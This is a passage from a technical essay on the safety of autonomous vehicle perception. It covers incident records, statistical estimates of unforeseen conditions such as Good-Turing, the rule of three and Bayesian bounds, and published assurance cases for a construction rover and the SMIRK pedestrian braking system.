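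Only the Tesla case concerns a phenomenon in the narrow sense of something that changes what a sensor records. A camera records nothing unusual when a pedestrian is away from a crossing or a car is between two cones, and the difficulty is in classifying the scene or deciding what to do. These cases support the general point that makers can be unprepared for conditions they had thought of, or easily could have. They provide little direct evidence about how well anyone can predict a detector's behaviour in fog.

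### The problem of hindsight

Every condition in the table seems obvious once it has caused an incident. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew the ending judged it more likely than those who did not, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. The same bias can affect investigators and readers of their reports, who always know the outcome.

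One safeguard is to count only evidence from before the crash. Tesla's monitor counts, as the company built it in 2021 because cameras can lose sight of the road. The flood water also counts, because the car's software was already designed to detect it. In the Uber case, public statistics showed that nearly three quarters of US pedestrian deaths in those years happened away from junctions. For the gaps between the cones in May, the only earlier evidence is the series of ramp closures in April, and it is debatable whether those closures should have led anyone to test cones.

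A condition can also be foreseeable without being an obvious priority. The CV-HAZOP list has 947 entries, including fog, dust and excessive light. A team with time to test only 50 of them properly would leave 897 untested. If a crash then matched one of those, critics could point to the entry and say that the team had been warned. It would be fairer to ask whether the team had good reasons for choosing its 50. Leaving out sun glare would be hard to justify for a car that relies on cameras alone, because glare occurs on most clear days.

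The classification also depends on how broadly someone describes the condition. Everyone could foresee roadworks, but far fewer people could foresee a gap between cones in the next lane while the car is avoiding another hazard. A critic can classify almost any surprise as a known unknown by describing it in general terms, and a maker can do the reverse by adding detail. An assurance case that states in advance which contexts the developers tested leaves less room for this argument.

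### What incident records leave out

A great advantage of these records over simulation is that the conditions and consequences are real, as with the glare in Rimrock. They also cover the whole vehicle, including its response to a correct detection. In San Antonio, measuring detection recall would not have tested that response.

Investigations and recalls do not establish how many times vehicles met the same condition without harm. If the nine Tesla crashes occurred in 10,000 encounters with severe glare, fog or dust, the rate would be one crash in about 1,100 encounters, a risk few people would accept. If there were 10 million encounters, it would be one in about 1.1 million. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode but not for mileage in poor visibility, so even complete answers would not show which rate is closer to the truth.

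The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA opened a separate audit after numerous Tesla reports arrived several months or more after the crashes. Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to the agency of "dangerous gaps" in the safety data it collects. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes crashes about which the public can learn little because the federal records are redacted.

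The definition of a relevant crash also matters. In its first letter, NHTSA counted a crash if FSD was engaged at any point from 30 seconds beforehand, but it shortened this to 15 seconds in the second letter. If a driver notices the fog, switches FSD off and crashes 20 seconds later, the crash would count under the first definition but not the second.

There does not seem to be a reliable count of incidents caused by bad weather impairing perception. Crash reports include the weather, so the ones that mention fog can be counted, but some of those crashes happen for other reasons, such as another driver running into the car. A detector can also miss a pedestrian in fog without a crash if the human driver brakes in time. Crash counts probably omit many perception failures in supervised systems such as FSD, because a crash usually requires both the system and the driver to fail.

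The incidents are also not independent. The seven Waymo cars that entered closed lanes in the Bay Area did so on the same day, ran related software, and may have met the same cones. These incidents reveal a serious fault, but they provide much less evidence about how often new problems appear than seven separate discoveries would.

Unknown unknowns are especially likely to be missing from these records. NHTSA found the Tesla crashes by looking for reduced visibility, a category it already had. If some unfamiliar pattern of light had caused a detector to miss a lorry on a clear day, investigators might have recorded only that the car failed to detect the lorry. To discover the pattern, they would need the camera images and the detector's output, and they would have to think of looking for it.

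Makers can observe many more events than regulators, including harmless ones. Waymo found the school-bus incident by monitoring its own fleet. A maker could record every time its monitor reports poor visibility, whether or not anything goes wrong, and check a random sample of other drives for fog or glare that the monitor missed. Together, these would provide the missing number of encounters and an estimate of how often the monitor misses them in real conditions.

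## Statistical estimates of the conditions a catalogue leaves out

A company that logs every unexpected condition its fleet encounters can estimate how often new ones will appear, even though nobody can predict what they will be. According to *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), developers of an autonomous system for an open environment can never dismiss this kind of ignorance completely. They can still quantify it with methods that require little more than counting.

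### Kinds seen exactly once

Suppose a fleet has logged 1,000 surprises, meaning events in which a car misjudged its surroundings for a reason missing from its makers' catalogue. Engineers sort the surprises into kinds by cause and find 40 kinds that have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind:

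U ≈ f₁ / n = 40 / 1,000 = 4%

Here n is the number of logged surprises and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. A surprise drawn at random from the log has no match among the other 999 only if it is the sole example of its kind, which is true of 40 in 1,000. The next surprise will also be compared with about 1,000 others, so its chance of being a new kind is about the same.

*Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in machine learning, gives the exact relation. If kind y makes up a share p of all surprises, then

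E[f₁ after n + 1 surprises] / (n + 1) = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

E is the average over many repetitions, and the sum runs over all kinds. Each term multiplies the chance of drawing a kind by the chance that it was absent from the first n surprises, so the sum is the expected chance that the next surprise is of a new kind. The relation holds whatever the shares are and does not require a guess at how many kinds exist.

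An estimate from a single log is still subject to chance. If another 20 kinds occurred exactly twice, the standard error is about √(40 + 2 × 20) / 1,000, or 0.9 percentage points, and plausible values run from about 2% to 6%. The estimate is also a share of surprises rather than of miles driven. If the fleet logs one surprise every 10,000 miles, 4% means a new kind about every 250,000 miles.

### Where the assumptions fail on the road

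The estimate assumes that surprises are independent draws, so it tends to be too low when they are clustered. For example, the seven Waymo cars that drove into closed lanes on the same day would count as seven examples of one kind and add nothing to f₁. Suppose 20 kinds in the log of 1,000 surprises have three records each, and each kind's records all come from one place on one day. If engineers count each group of three as a single event, the log has 960 surprises, including 60 kinds that occurred only once, and the estimate rises from 4% to about 6%.

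Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, describes a larger cluster of failures in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* If all the traffic lights in a city go out and 98% of cars cope, a fleet of 1,000 still has 20 cars in trouble at once.

The estimates also assume that the mix of surprises stays the same. As Rueß and Burton note, the operating domain can shift over time and produce conditions that nobody considered during design. For example, developers can't use a summer log to predict the surprises that the first snow will bring. Software updates change the mix too. Developers could use only the records from the current version, but then they would have far fewer.

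Finally, engineers have to recognise a new kind of condition when it occurs, and a miss that causes no harm may never enter the log. The count of new kinds also depends on how finely engineers sort the logged events, because finer sorting leaves more kinds with a single example.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) demonstrate this in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from motion sensors worn on the body. Sorting 1,533 short recordings by activity gave 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement as well gave 78. The share of the data in states with few examples grew each time. There is no correct level of detail, but for driving it would be sensible to count two surprises as the same kind if one repair would fix both.

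Pal and colleagues also report that about 95% of the probability lies in states with fewer than five examples, both for finely sorted motion data and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. The hospital figure is unsurprising with so few records. They calculated both figures from observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to unseen states, so the figures measure the share of probability in rarely seen states rather than unseen ones. There does not seem to be a published Good-Turing estimate for surprises in real driving.

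### The rule of three

If no kind has occurred exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, which is too optimistic for any finite log. An upper bound is more useful here. Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials and never occurs. The chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is the calculation by which 300 randomly chosen images without fog put the share of foggy images below about 1%, and an uncertainty wrapper uses the same reasoning for a leaf without errors.

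The rule covers every cause of an event, including causes that nobody has listed, but it requires very long test distances. US drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites a RAND Corporation analysis showing that an automated car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the distance to about 435 million miles, and strictly speaking, any software change that affects safety restarts the count.

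In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) recommends testing for three to ten times the distance at which one critical mishap is acceptable. If one mishap per 100 million miles is acceptable, the upper end is a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

### When a collection of scenarios is complete

Developers who test in simulation need to know whether their list of traffic scenarios, such as "lane change" or "cut-in", includes every type that occurs on the road. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats this as the coupon collector's problem of working out how many football stickers a collector must buy at random to get the full set.

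The method starts with the known types and their frequencies, then adds one imaginary type with a small probability, p_new. A computer draws types at random until every one has appeared, repeats this many times, and reports the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the runs. If the developers have collected more samples than that and found no new type, they conclude that no missing type has a probability as high as p_new.

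In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues applied the method to real traffic. They used highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways, and trained a network to sort three-second scenes into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The table compares the number of samples required for these categories with the number required for three of Hauer and colleagues' invented distributions.

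| Data | Known types | p_new = 0.001 | p_new = 0.0001 | p_new = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented motorway | 15 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Invented motorway | 45 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| Invented city | 30 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| highD | 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| highD | 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| highD | 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Most of the figures are close to 3 / p_new, so the method largely reproduces the rule of three. The main exceptions occur where the list already contains types rarer than p_new, since a complete set has to include those as well. At 99% confidence the factor is about 4.6 instead of 3. For the invented motorway with 45 types, ruling out a missing type that has a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes 46,561 samples, so the imagined collection of 50,000 is large enough. Ruling out a type ten times rarer would take 512,982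 samples.

Roßberg and colleagues say their results contradict Hauer and colleagues, who found that the number of known types made no difference. The two findings can be reconciled because finer sorting creates rarer categories, and the rarest one determines how many draws are needed. A category with one example among the 9,841 training scenes has an estimated frequency of about 1 in 10,000, so it requires about 30,000 draws. That would explain the jump at 128 categories. The same recordings are therefore complete at the 0.001 level with 64 categories but far from complete with 128.

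However, the highD result is weak evidence about real roads. Roßberg and colleagues balanced the data so that lane keeping and lane changes to the left and right were about equally common, so the frequencies do not match actual traffic. Their network also assigns every scene to the nearest existing category and cannot flag a scene as new. The scenes contain only the positions and speeds of vehicles, so the study does not address weather or perception. Hauer and colleagues warn more generally that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of the mountains.

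The conclusion also applies only to each missing type separately. Ten thousand missing types with a probability of one in a million each would all be far below a limit of 1 in 10,000, yet together they would make up 1% of traffic. This would be detectable from the log. About 500 of 50,000 samples would belong to such types, and nearly all of the types observed would appear only once, so the Good-Turing estimate would be close to 1%.

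### Why fixing surprises may barely help

Koopman used two invented distributions to show what a large number of rare types of dangerous surprise would mean for road testing. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and the developers test for a billion miles and fix every type they find. The Good-Turing figures and the number of types seen once follow from Koopman's assumptions.

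| | Few kinds | Very many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds found in a billion miles | Almost certainly all 100 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |
| Good-Turing estimate | About 0% | About 99% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | No surprises left | 1.01 million |

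If surprises come in only a few kinds, testing solves the problem, but if they come in very many, the developers repair a thousand faults and the car is only 1% better. A company can tell which situation it is in from the share of surprises that are new, but not from the number of surprises per mile alone, which early in the test would be the same in both cases. It could publish a plot of the share of new surprises against mileage, which would be more informative than its total mileage.

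The second pattern is usually called a "heavy tail distribution", and Koopman put a question mark after the term when he applied it to the real world. In a comment on the forum post *What's hard about long tails*, a reader objects that having many possible failures does not make them likely. This is correct, and Koopman's example allows for it by fixing the overall rate at one surprise per million miles. If the rare kinds together caused only one surprise per 10 billion miles, there would be little need to find them.

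The example also assumes that each fix works for exactly one kind. One fix may work for many, for instance if a detector trained on a variety of fallen cargo learns to avoid any large object on the road. Koopman accepts in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. But he also warns in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that retraining does not always remove the fault, and suspects that removing it is harder in systems where a single network handles everything from camera image to steering.

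### Fleets, gradual expansion and general caution

A large fleet finds rare kinds of dangerous surprise sooner, and every car can then receive the fix. In Koopman's second distribution, a fleet that drives 10 billion miles a year would encounter about 63% of the kinds in ten years and 95% in thirty. It would also encounter about 10,000 dangerous surprises in the first year. Koopman expects problems to increase as robotaxi companies expand, because more cars in more cities encounter more unusual situations.

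Developers can limit this exposure by widening the ODD slowly, starting with a few streets in fair weather. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a formal version called confidence bootstrapping. The company first allows a small amount of driving, for which it can justify a modest prediction of safe operation, and each safe period supports a prediction for a longer one. This works best while conditions stay the same, because a new city or season has unexpected conditions of its own and the earlier evidence applies to it only partly.

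A car can also slow down as a precaution without identifying what is wrong. Halving its speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter, whether dust, glare or something nobody has named is hiding a pedestrian. Robotaxis can request help from a remote human assistant, which Koopman considers essential for their general use at present. But the car has to detect that it needs help, and learned components tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant then has to understand the scene, which can take tens of seconds. At 30 mph, a car travels almost 300 yards in 20 seconds, so it must be able to slow down or stop safely without waiting for the assistant.

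General caution is probably the best of these replies to the heavy-tail argument, because its benefit does not depend on how many kinds of unusual condition there are. But the car needs a reliable way to detect that something is unusual. If it slows down for every harmless oddity, it has the same false-alarm problem as a poor behaviour model.

### Conservative Bayesian bounds

The rule of three leaves out what developers knew before the road test. Bayesian methods include that knowledge in a prior distribution, which gives how probable each possible accident rate seemed before the test, and then update the distribution with the test results. Developers can rarely justify a complete distribution, but they may be able to justify a single statement, such as 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver.

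Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, which searches all the priors consistent with that statement for the one that gives the least confidence after the test. If the test produces no deaths, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability on the target rate, ε, and 10% just above the rate the developers want to rule out, p. After n miles, their confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is at least

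0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ]

With p equal to the human rate, this reaches 95% after 69 million miles, compared with 275 million under the rule of three. If the developers are only 10% confident at the start, they need 476 million miles.

Most of the reduction in test miles comes from the prior. A car as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a death, so passing the test is only modest evidence. The initial 90% confidence also has to allow for conditions nobody has thought of, but the design reviews and simulations behind it mostly cover known conditions. The method handles uncertainty carefully in its mathematics, but it cannot supply a justified figure for the unknown conditions.

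Such judgements matter a lot when a car moves to a new city. After 69 million safe miles in the first city, developers need about 19 million more in the second if they are 99% sure that the car is at least as safe there, and about 170 million if they are only 80% sure.

The level of detail in the log also affects how much confidence it can support. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Their assessor is confident that the monitor is accurate overall but can't justify a minimum rate for either type of failure. If the log records one missed danger, the guaranteed confidence drops to zero and no number of later successes restores it, because the assessor's beliefs allow for an accurate monitor that never fails in this way. Confidence recovers after a finite number of successes if the log records only "one failure", so the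 less informative log gives the more optimistic result. Their numbers are illustrative, not from real vehicles.

### How severe an unseen condition could be

None of these estimates identifies the missing condition, so engineers cannot use them to fix anything. They also leave out severity, which is a larger omission. Koopman compares severe crashes to a lottery jackpot with odds of 1 in 292 million. Someone who studied a million tickets would probably never see a winning one and might conclude that the jackpot did not exist.

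The Good-Turing estimate for the example fleet is 4% regardless of how many new kinds of surprise are fatal. A new kind appears every 250,000 miles. If one new kind in 1,000 kills someone, the fleet causes one death per 250 million miles, which is better than the human rate of one per 92 million. If one in ten does, it causes one death per 2.5 million miles, about 37 times the human rate.

Pal and colleagues define a version of their measure that weights each state by its consequences, but nobody can weight a state that nobody has imagined. The best available substitutes are the 40 kinds seen once, because they stand in for new kinds in the Good-Turing argument. If none of them caused a death, then by the rule of three up to 3/40, or 7.5%, of new kinds could still be deadly, which would mean one death per 3.3 million miles. Applying the rule directly to the 10 million miles behind the log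 gives the same limit, so sorting the surprises into kinds adds no information about their severity.

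## Published assurance cases and how they use behaviour models

Catalogues, simulated tests, behaviour models, trials in real weather and statistical estimates each partly address whether a vehicle is safe. In an assurance case, developers have to combine them into one argument that a reviewer can follow. Two research groups have published such arguments for vehicles that find pedestrians with a learned detector. One group equips its rover with behaviour models for expected conditions, and the other restricts its braking system to clear weather.

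### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw an assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of shapes connected by arrows. A rectangle contains a goal, which is a claim about the system. A parallelogram contains a strategy, which explains how the argument breaks the claim into narrower ones. Every branch should end in a circle, called a solution, that names a piece of evidence such as a test report. Ovals and rounded boxes contain the assumptions, justifications and context on which a claim depends.

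Langford gives a small example for a rover, a wheeled robot that drives itself:

| Element | Content | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Claim C1 | The rover navigates its environment safely | (top claim) |
| Strategy S1 | Validate the rover before use | C1 |
| Claim C2 | The rover meets its requirements in checks at design time | C1, through S1 |
| Solutions Sn1 to Sn3 | Formal proofs, test results and simulation | C2 |
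| Strategy S2 | Analyse the rover while it is running | C1 |
| Claim C3 | The rover still meets its requirements when conditions change | C1, through S2 |
| Solution Sn4 | Repeated evaluation of a model of the requirements | C3 |

The diagram lets a reviewer object to a specific step. In another of Langford's diagrams, a rover must visit a series of points on patrol, and an oval records the assumption that it can reach all of them. If a pile of bricks blocks the way to one, the claim loses its support even though none of the evidence has changed. But the shapes don't show how strong the evidence is, since a circle labelled "test results" looks the same for five trials as for five thousand.

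### MoDALAS: a rover in a dust cloud

The rover produces solution Sn4 while driving, so Sn4 does not exist when the engineers draw the diagram. Langford and colleagues at Michigan State University developed the software for this, MoDALAS (Model-Driven Assurance for Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems). They built a prototype into the software of a rover about a metre long. Their example is a construction site, where small rovers carry tools and record progress.

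The rover's detector was trained on images taken mostly in clear weather. A lorry leaving the site raises a cloud of dust near a worker. Langford has already used Enlil to build a behaviour model for simulated dust, rainfall and lens flare. The model sorts each camera image into one of three categories, each with its own limits on distance (in metres) and speed (in metres per second).

| Loss of recall | Category | Response | Least distance from objects | Highest speed |
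|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Little impact | Drive normally | 0.5 or 0.8 | 0.4 or 0.3 |
| 5% to under 10% | Degraded | Slow down and keep more distance | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 10% or more | Compromised | Stop | (none) | 0 |

A rover at the loosest normal limits would reach an object in its path in 1.25 seconds. At the limits for degraded detection, it would take 5 seconds, which gives the rover or the worker more time to react.

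The limits come from a second diagram, a goal model in a notation called KAOS. It sets out what the rover has to do, whereas the GSN diagram sets out why people should believe that the rover is safe. It also contains obstacles, which are events that threaten a goal. Each obstacle can have a resolution, an extra goal that applies when the event occurs. For example, the resolution for degraded detection is to slow down and keep more distance, and the resolution for compromised detection is to stop. Each goal has a formula, such as "speed ≤ 0.2", that the software can check against current readings. The software joins these formulas into one logical expression that has to be true.

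The limits are formulas, so a reviewer can check them, and one pair is probably swapped. The published expression allows the rover to drive at 0.4 metres per second and pass within 0.5 metres when it has detected a pedestrian, but restricts it to 0.3 metres per second and a distance of 0.8 metres when it hasn't.

When the dust cloud appears, the software goes through a loop of four steps:

1. Monitor: the behaviour model processes the new camera image, and its output changes from "little impact" to "degraded".
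2. Analyse: the software evaluates the expression again. The obstacle now applies, but the rover is still driving at its normal speed, so the expression is false. The software looks up a stored response whose starting condition matches the obstacle.
3. Plan: it translates "slow down and keep more distance" into two settings of the rover's path planner.
4. Execute: it changes the settings once it is safe to do so. It would not halt the rover in the middle of a fast turn, for example.

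When the dust clears, the category returns to "little impact" and the same loop restores the previous settings. In a second scenario, sunlight reflected from a parked vehicle's windscreen causes a lens flare. The behaviour model returns "compromised", and the software sets the maximum speed to zero until the flare is gone.

A third scenario deals with requirements that allow small shortfalls. The rover needs a friction reading of 2 newtons for assured braking, but Langford accepts anything above 1.5. A reading of 1.9 scores (1.9 − 1.5) / 0.5, or 0.8, and the tyre pressure scores 0.95. The software uses the lower score, 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the rover continues. Under the strict requirement, it would have called a human supervisor because of what might be sensor noise. Langford relaxes only the braking checks and keeps the dust limits strict.

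### What the rover demonstration shows

The scenarios show that explicit, reviewable requirements can let a behaviour model's output change how a vehicle drives, but they provide almost no evidence about how well this protects anyone. Langford describes each scenario step by step but does not report how many runs there were, how often the model output the wrong category, or how long after the dust arrived the vehicle changed speed. The published images show simulated dust, rain and flare added to a picture of a building site. Enlil's published accuracy figures cover fog, lens flare, raindrops and rainfall, but not dust, the phenomenon in the main example.

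The categories also use only overall recall. In the Enlil experiments, Langford had a separate category for conditions that mainly affect pedestrians, but the rover's categories omit it. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 objects, of which 200 are people, and dust makes the detector miss another 40 objects. Overall recall falls by 4 percentage points, which counts as "little impact". If all 40 are people, the detector misses an additional fifth of the people in the test set.

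A wrong category would also make the assurance case wrong. If the behaviour model mistakes heavy dust for light dust, the logical expression evaluates to true and the software records that the rover meets all its requirements. Solution Sn4 then supports a false claim of safety. A better diagram would include a separate claim, with its own evidence, that the behaviour model is accurate enough, so that a reviewer could see how much of the case depends on the model's accuracy.

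### SMIRK: emergency braking on an empty road

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023), in *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, avoid the problem of dust by excluding it from the operational design domain (ODD). SMIRK is an open-source system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, and it runs only in a commercial driving simulator. Its ODD is a country road with one lane, clear markings and green fields on either side. The sun is overhead, the sensors are clean, and the car drives at no more than 70 km/h with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so that they could complete the whole argument, which is still long.

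When a radar detects an object that the car would reach in under four seconds, a neural network of the YOLOv5 family checks the camera image for a pedestrian. At 70 km/h, a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, so the main requirements apply up to 80 metres. If the network detects a pedestrian, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and simple rules check that the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

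In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues identified two ways SMIRK could cause harm. It may miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, but the driver can still brake. It may also brake for a harmless object, which they call ghost braking. That could be fatal too, and the driver cannot counteract it. The monitor is meant to prevent ghost braking.

To build the argument, the team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a process from the University of York. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, the training, independent verification and deployment. Developers produce 34 items, from test logs to datasets, and assemble them into GSN diagrams. Readers can then trace one concern through the whole project. For example, SMIRK has to recognise pedestrians whatever they look like, so the data have to include every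 type of pedestrian in the ODD, and the test report gives separate results for men, women and children.

People checked the documents as well as the software. Reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the requirements separately, then compared their findings. Borg and colleagues used the overlap between these findings to estimate how much work remained, just as the overlap between two catalogues can indicate how many conditions both have missed.

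### How the monitor affects the results

The simulator has eight human figures. Borg and colleagues had each figure walk or run through the same 616 scenarios, and used simple shapes such as cones and pyramids as objects that should not trigger braking. They trained the detector and the monitor on three figures, used two more for testing during development, and kept the remaining three for the final test: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker.

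The monitor is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones. If the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, the monitor rejects the object and the car doesn't brake for it. A rejection is permanent, under the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". The monitor proved unreliable at close range, so it doesn't check objects less than 10 metres away.

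Engineers who had taken no part in developing the detector ran the final test on 208,884 images.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

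SMIRK meets all four limits in the table with the monitor, but would fail the limit on false detections without it. The monitor rejected every simple shape and cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it also increased missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were of the road worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the woman. None of the three figures in the training data wears work clothes, which probably explains why the monitor flagged the road worker as unfamiliar. All the figures went through the same scenarios, so about a third of the images within 50 metres should show him. On that basis, SMIRK missed him in about 8% of those images, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues check the limits separately for children, whom they consider the most difficult group, but not for the road worker.

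The paper gives two values for another limit. The written requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the system misses a pedestrian in no more than one image. That allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the table of results allows 3%. With the monitor, 2.3% failed, so SMIRK meets only the looser limit.

The team then tested the complete system in simulated driving. From 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position and speed, they selected 25 scenarios that together covered every pair of values. SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25, including the four with the road worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking hardly reduced the impact speed. In the other, braking cut the speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. SMIRK did not brake in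 any of the 13 scenarios with simple shapes. The team repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10%, and those passed too.

These results are good evidence for the simulated road but much weaker evidence for a real one. The images in the final test come from three human figures and about 1,850 simulated walks, so they are far from 200,000 independent samples. Borg and colleagues point out that a simulated scene contains only what somebody has put there, so the detector had very little chance to mistake a bush or a road sign for a person. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all the simple shapes had another. The team did not systematically analyse how the argument would carry over to a real vehicle. Their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the published material largely conceals who did what and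 includes a disclaimer that SMIRK is only for simulators.

### Naming conditions or excluding them

In MoDALAS, rain is on a list of named phenomena, and a behaviour model predicts how it will affect the rover's detector. SMIRK instead places rain outside the ODD, so the developers don't have to measure its effect.

The two systems also respond differently to an alarm. The rover becomes more cautious when its behaviour model raises one, whereas SMIRK does nothing when its monitor raises one, so the pedestrian's safety depends on the driver. This is defensible for a system that only assists an attentive driver, but in a driverless car, rejecting an unfamiliar pedestrian would be dangerous because no driver could intervene.

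SMIRK's monitor is also of little use if the car drives into fog. It runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so if fog hides the pedestrian completely, the monitor never receives an image. An early version compared the whole image with the training data. Borg and colleagues found it promising for nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not tell simple shapes from people, because a small object makes little difference to a whole image. The final version examines only the area around the detected object.

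A narrow ODD protects people only if something keeps the vehicle inside it. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens when a learned component has this job and makes a mistake. Their example is a feature that allows hands-free driving on divided highways with clear lane markings. If perception wrongly reports that the road qualifies, the driver may let go of the wheel when the car still needs steering. Because the driver remains responsible, a conventional malfunction analysis gave this event the lowest rating, which carries no special safety requirements. An analysis under ISO 21448 found that the event could cause severe injuries and that the remaining risk should be assessed. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend cross-checking road conditions with different kinds of sensor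 and designing the logic to prioritise avoiding false permission.

Developers who exclude fog therefore still need to know how reliably the car detects it. That is usually easier to establish than how well the detector finds pedestrians in fog, since a visibility sensor can help. However, excluding fog means the car can't drive even in fog thin enough for the detector to work.

### Six premises

A manufacturer might argue that its car is safe in rain, dust and glare because a behaviour model for each phenomenon will warn the car in time. This argument needs six premises, which in GSN would be parallel claims under one strategy. The table applies these premises to the rover.

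| Premise | How it could fail on a building site | What the rover case offers |
|---|---|---|
| The list of phenomena is adequate | Steam from a burst pipe is not on the list | Three phenomena, without a procedure for finding others |
| The simulation is faithful | Real dust is patchier than simulated dust | No comparison with real dust |
| The behaviour model is accurate | It classifies heavy dust as light | No accuracy figure for dust |
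| The models cover combinations | Low sun lights up the dust from behind | Examples of each phenomenon separately |
| The fallback is safe | The rover stops in the path of a lorry | Limits on speed and distance, without a test of whether they prevent collisions |
| The remainder is acceptable | Too much driving takes place without a warning | No target for the remaining risk |

The gaps show how much a manufacturer would have to add to the rover example to complete the safety argument. They are not a criticism of the software, since Langford doesn't present the rover as a finished safety argument. The reality gap is relevant to the second premise, and statistical bounds on undiscovered conditions are relevant to the last.

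A fallback of keeping a greater distance from objects protects only the people the rover senses. Its lidar and pair of cameras can measure the distance to an obstacle even if the detector doesn't recognise it as a person, but dust can disturb those sensors too. Driving more slowly helps whether or not the rover senses the person. Stopping is a reasonable last resort for a slow rover on a building site, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. Each combination of category and driving situation therefore needs its own fallback, with evidence that it works.

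All six premises have to hold, so moderate confidence in each does not give much confidence in the conclusion. If a manufacturer is 90% sure of each premise, it can be only 53% (0.9⁶) sure of all six if the premises are independent, and only 40% sure if no two can fail together. It can be 90% sure of all six only if they either all hold or all fail. Strong evidence for one premise, such as an excellent behaviour model, cannot raise confidence in all six above confidence in the least certain premise.

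### From a miss rate to time without a warning

The last premise calls for a number, and a simple version is easy to calculate. Suppose rain heavy enough to harm detection fills 2% of a car's driving time, and the behaviour model fails to recognise 10% of it:

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002

The car then spends 0.2% of its time in harmful rain without a warning, or one hour in every 500. With several phenomena, the total is

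h₁m₁ + h₂m₂ + … + u

where h is the share of driving time in which a phenomenon is harmful, m is the share of that time its model misses, and u is the share of time in harmful conditions for which there is no model. Suppose glare is harmful for 1% of the time and its model misses 20%, which adds another 0.2%. If u is 0.5%, the total is 0.9%. Halving the misses in rain would reduce it only to 0.8%, so the manufacturer would do better to look for the conditions behind u.

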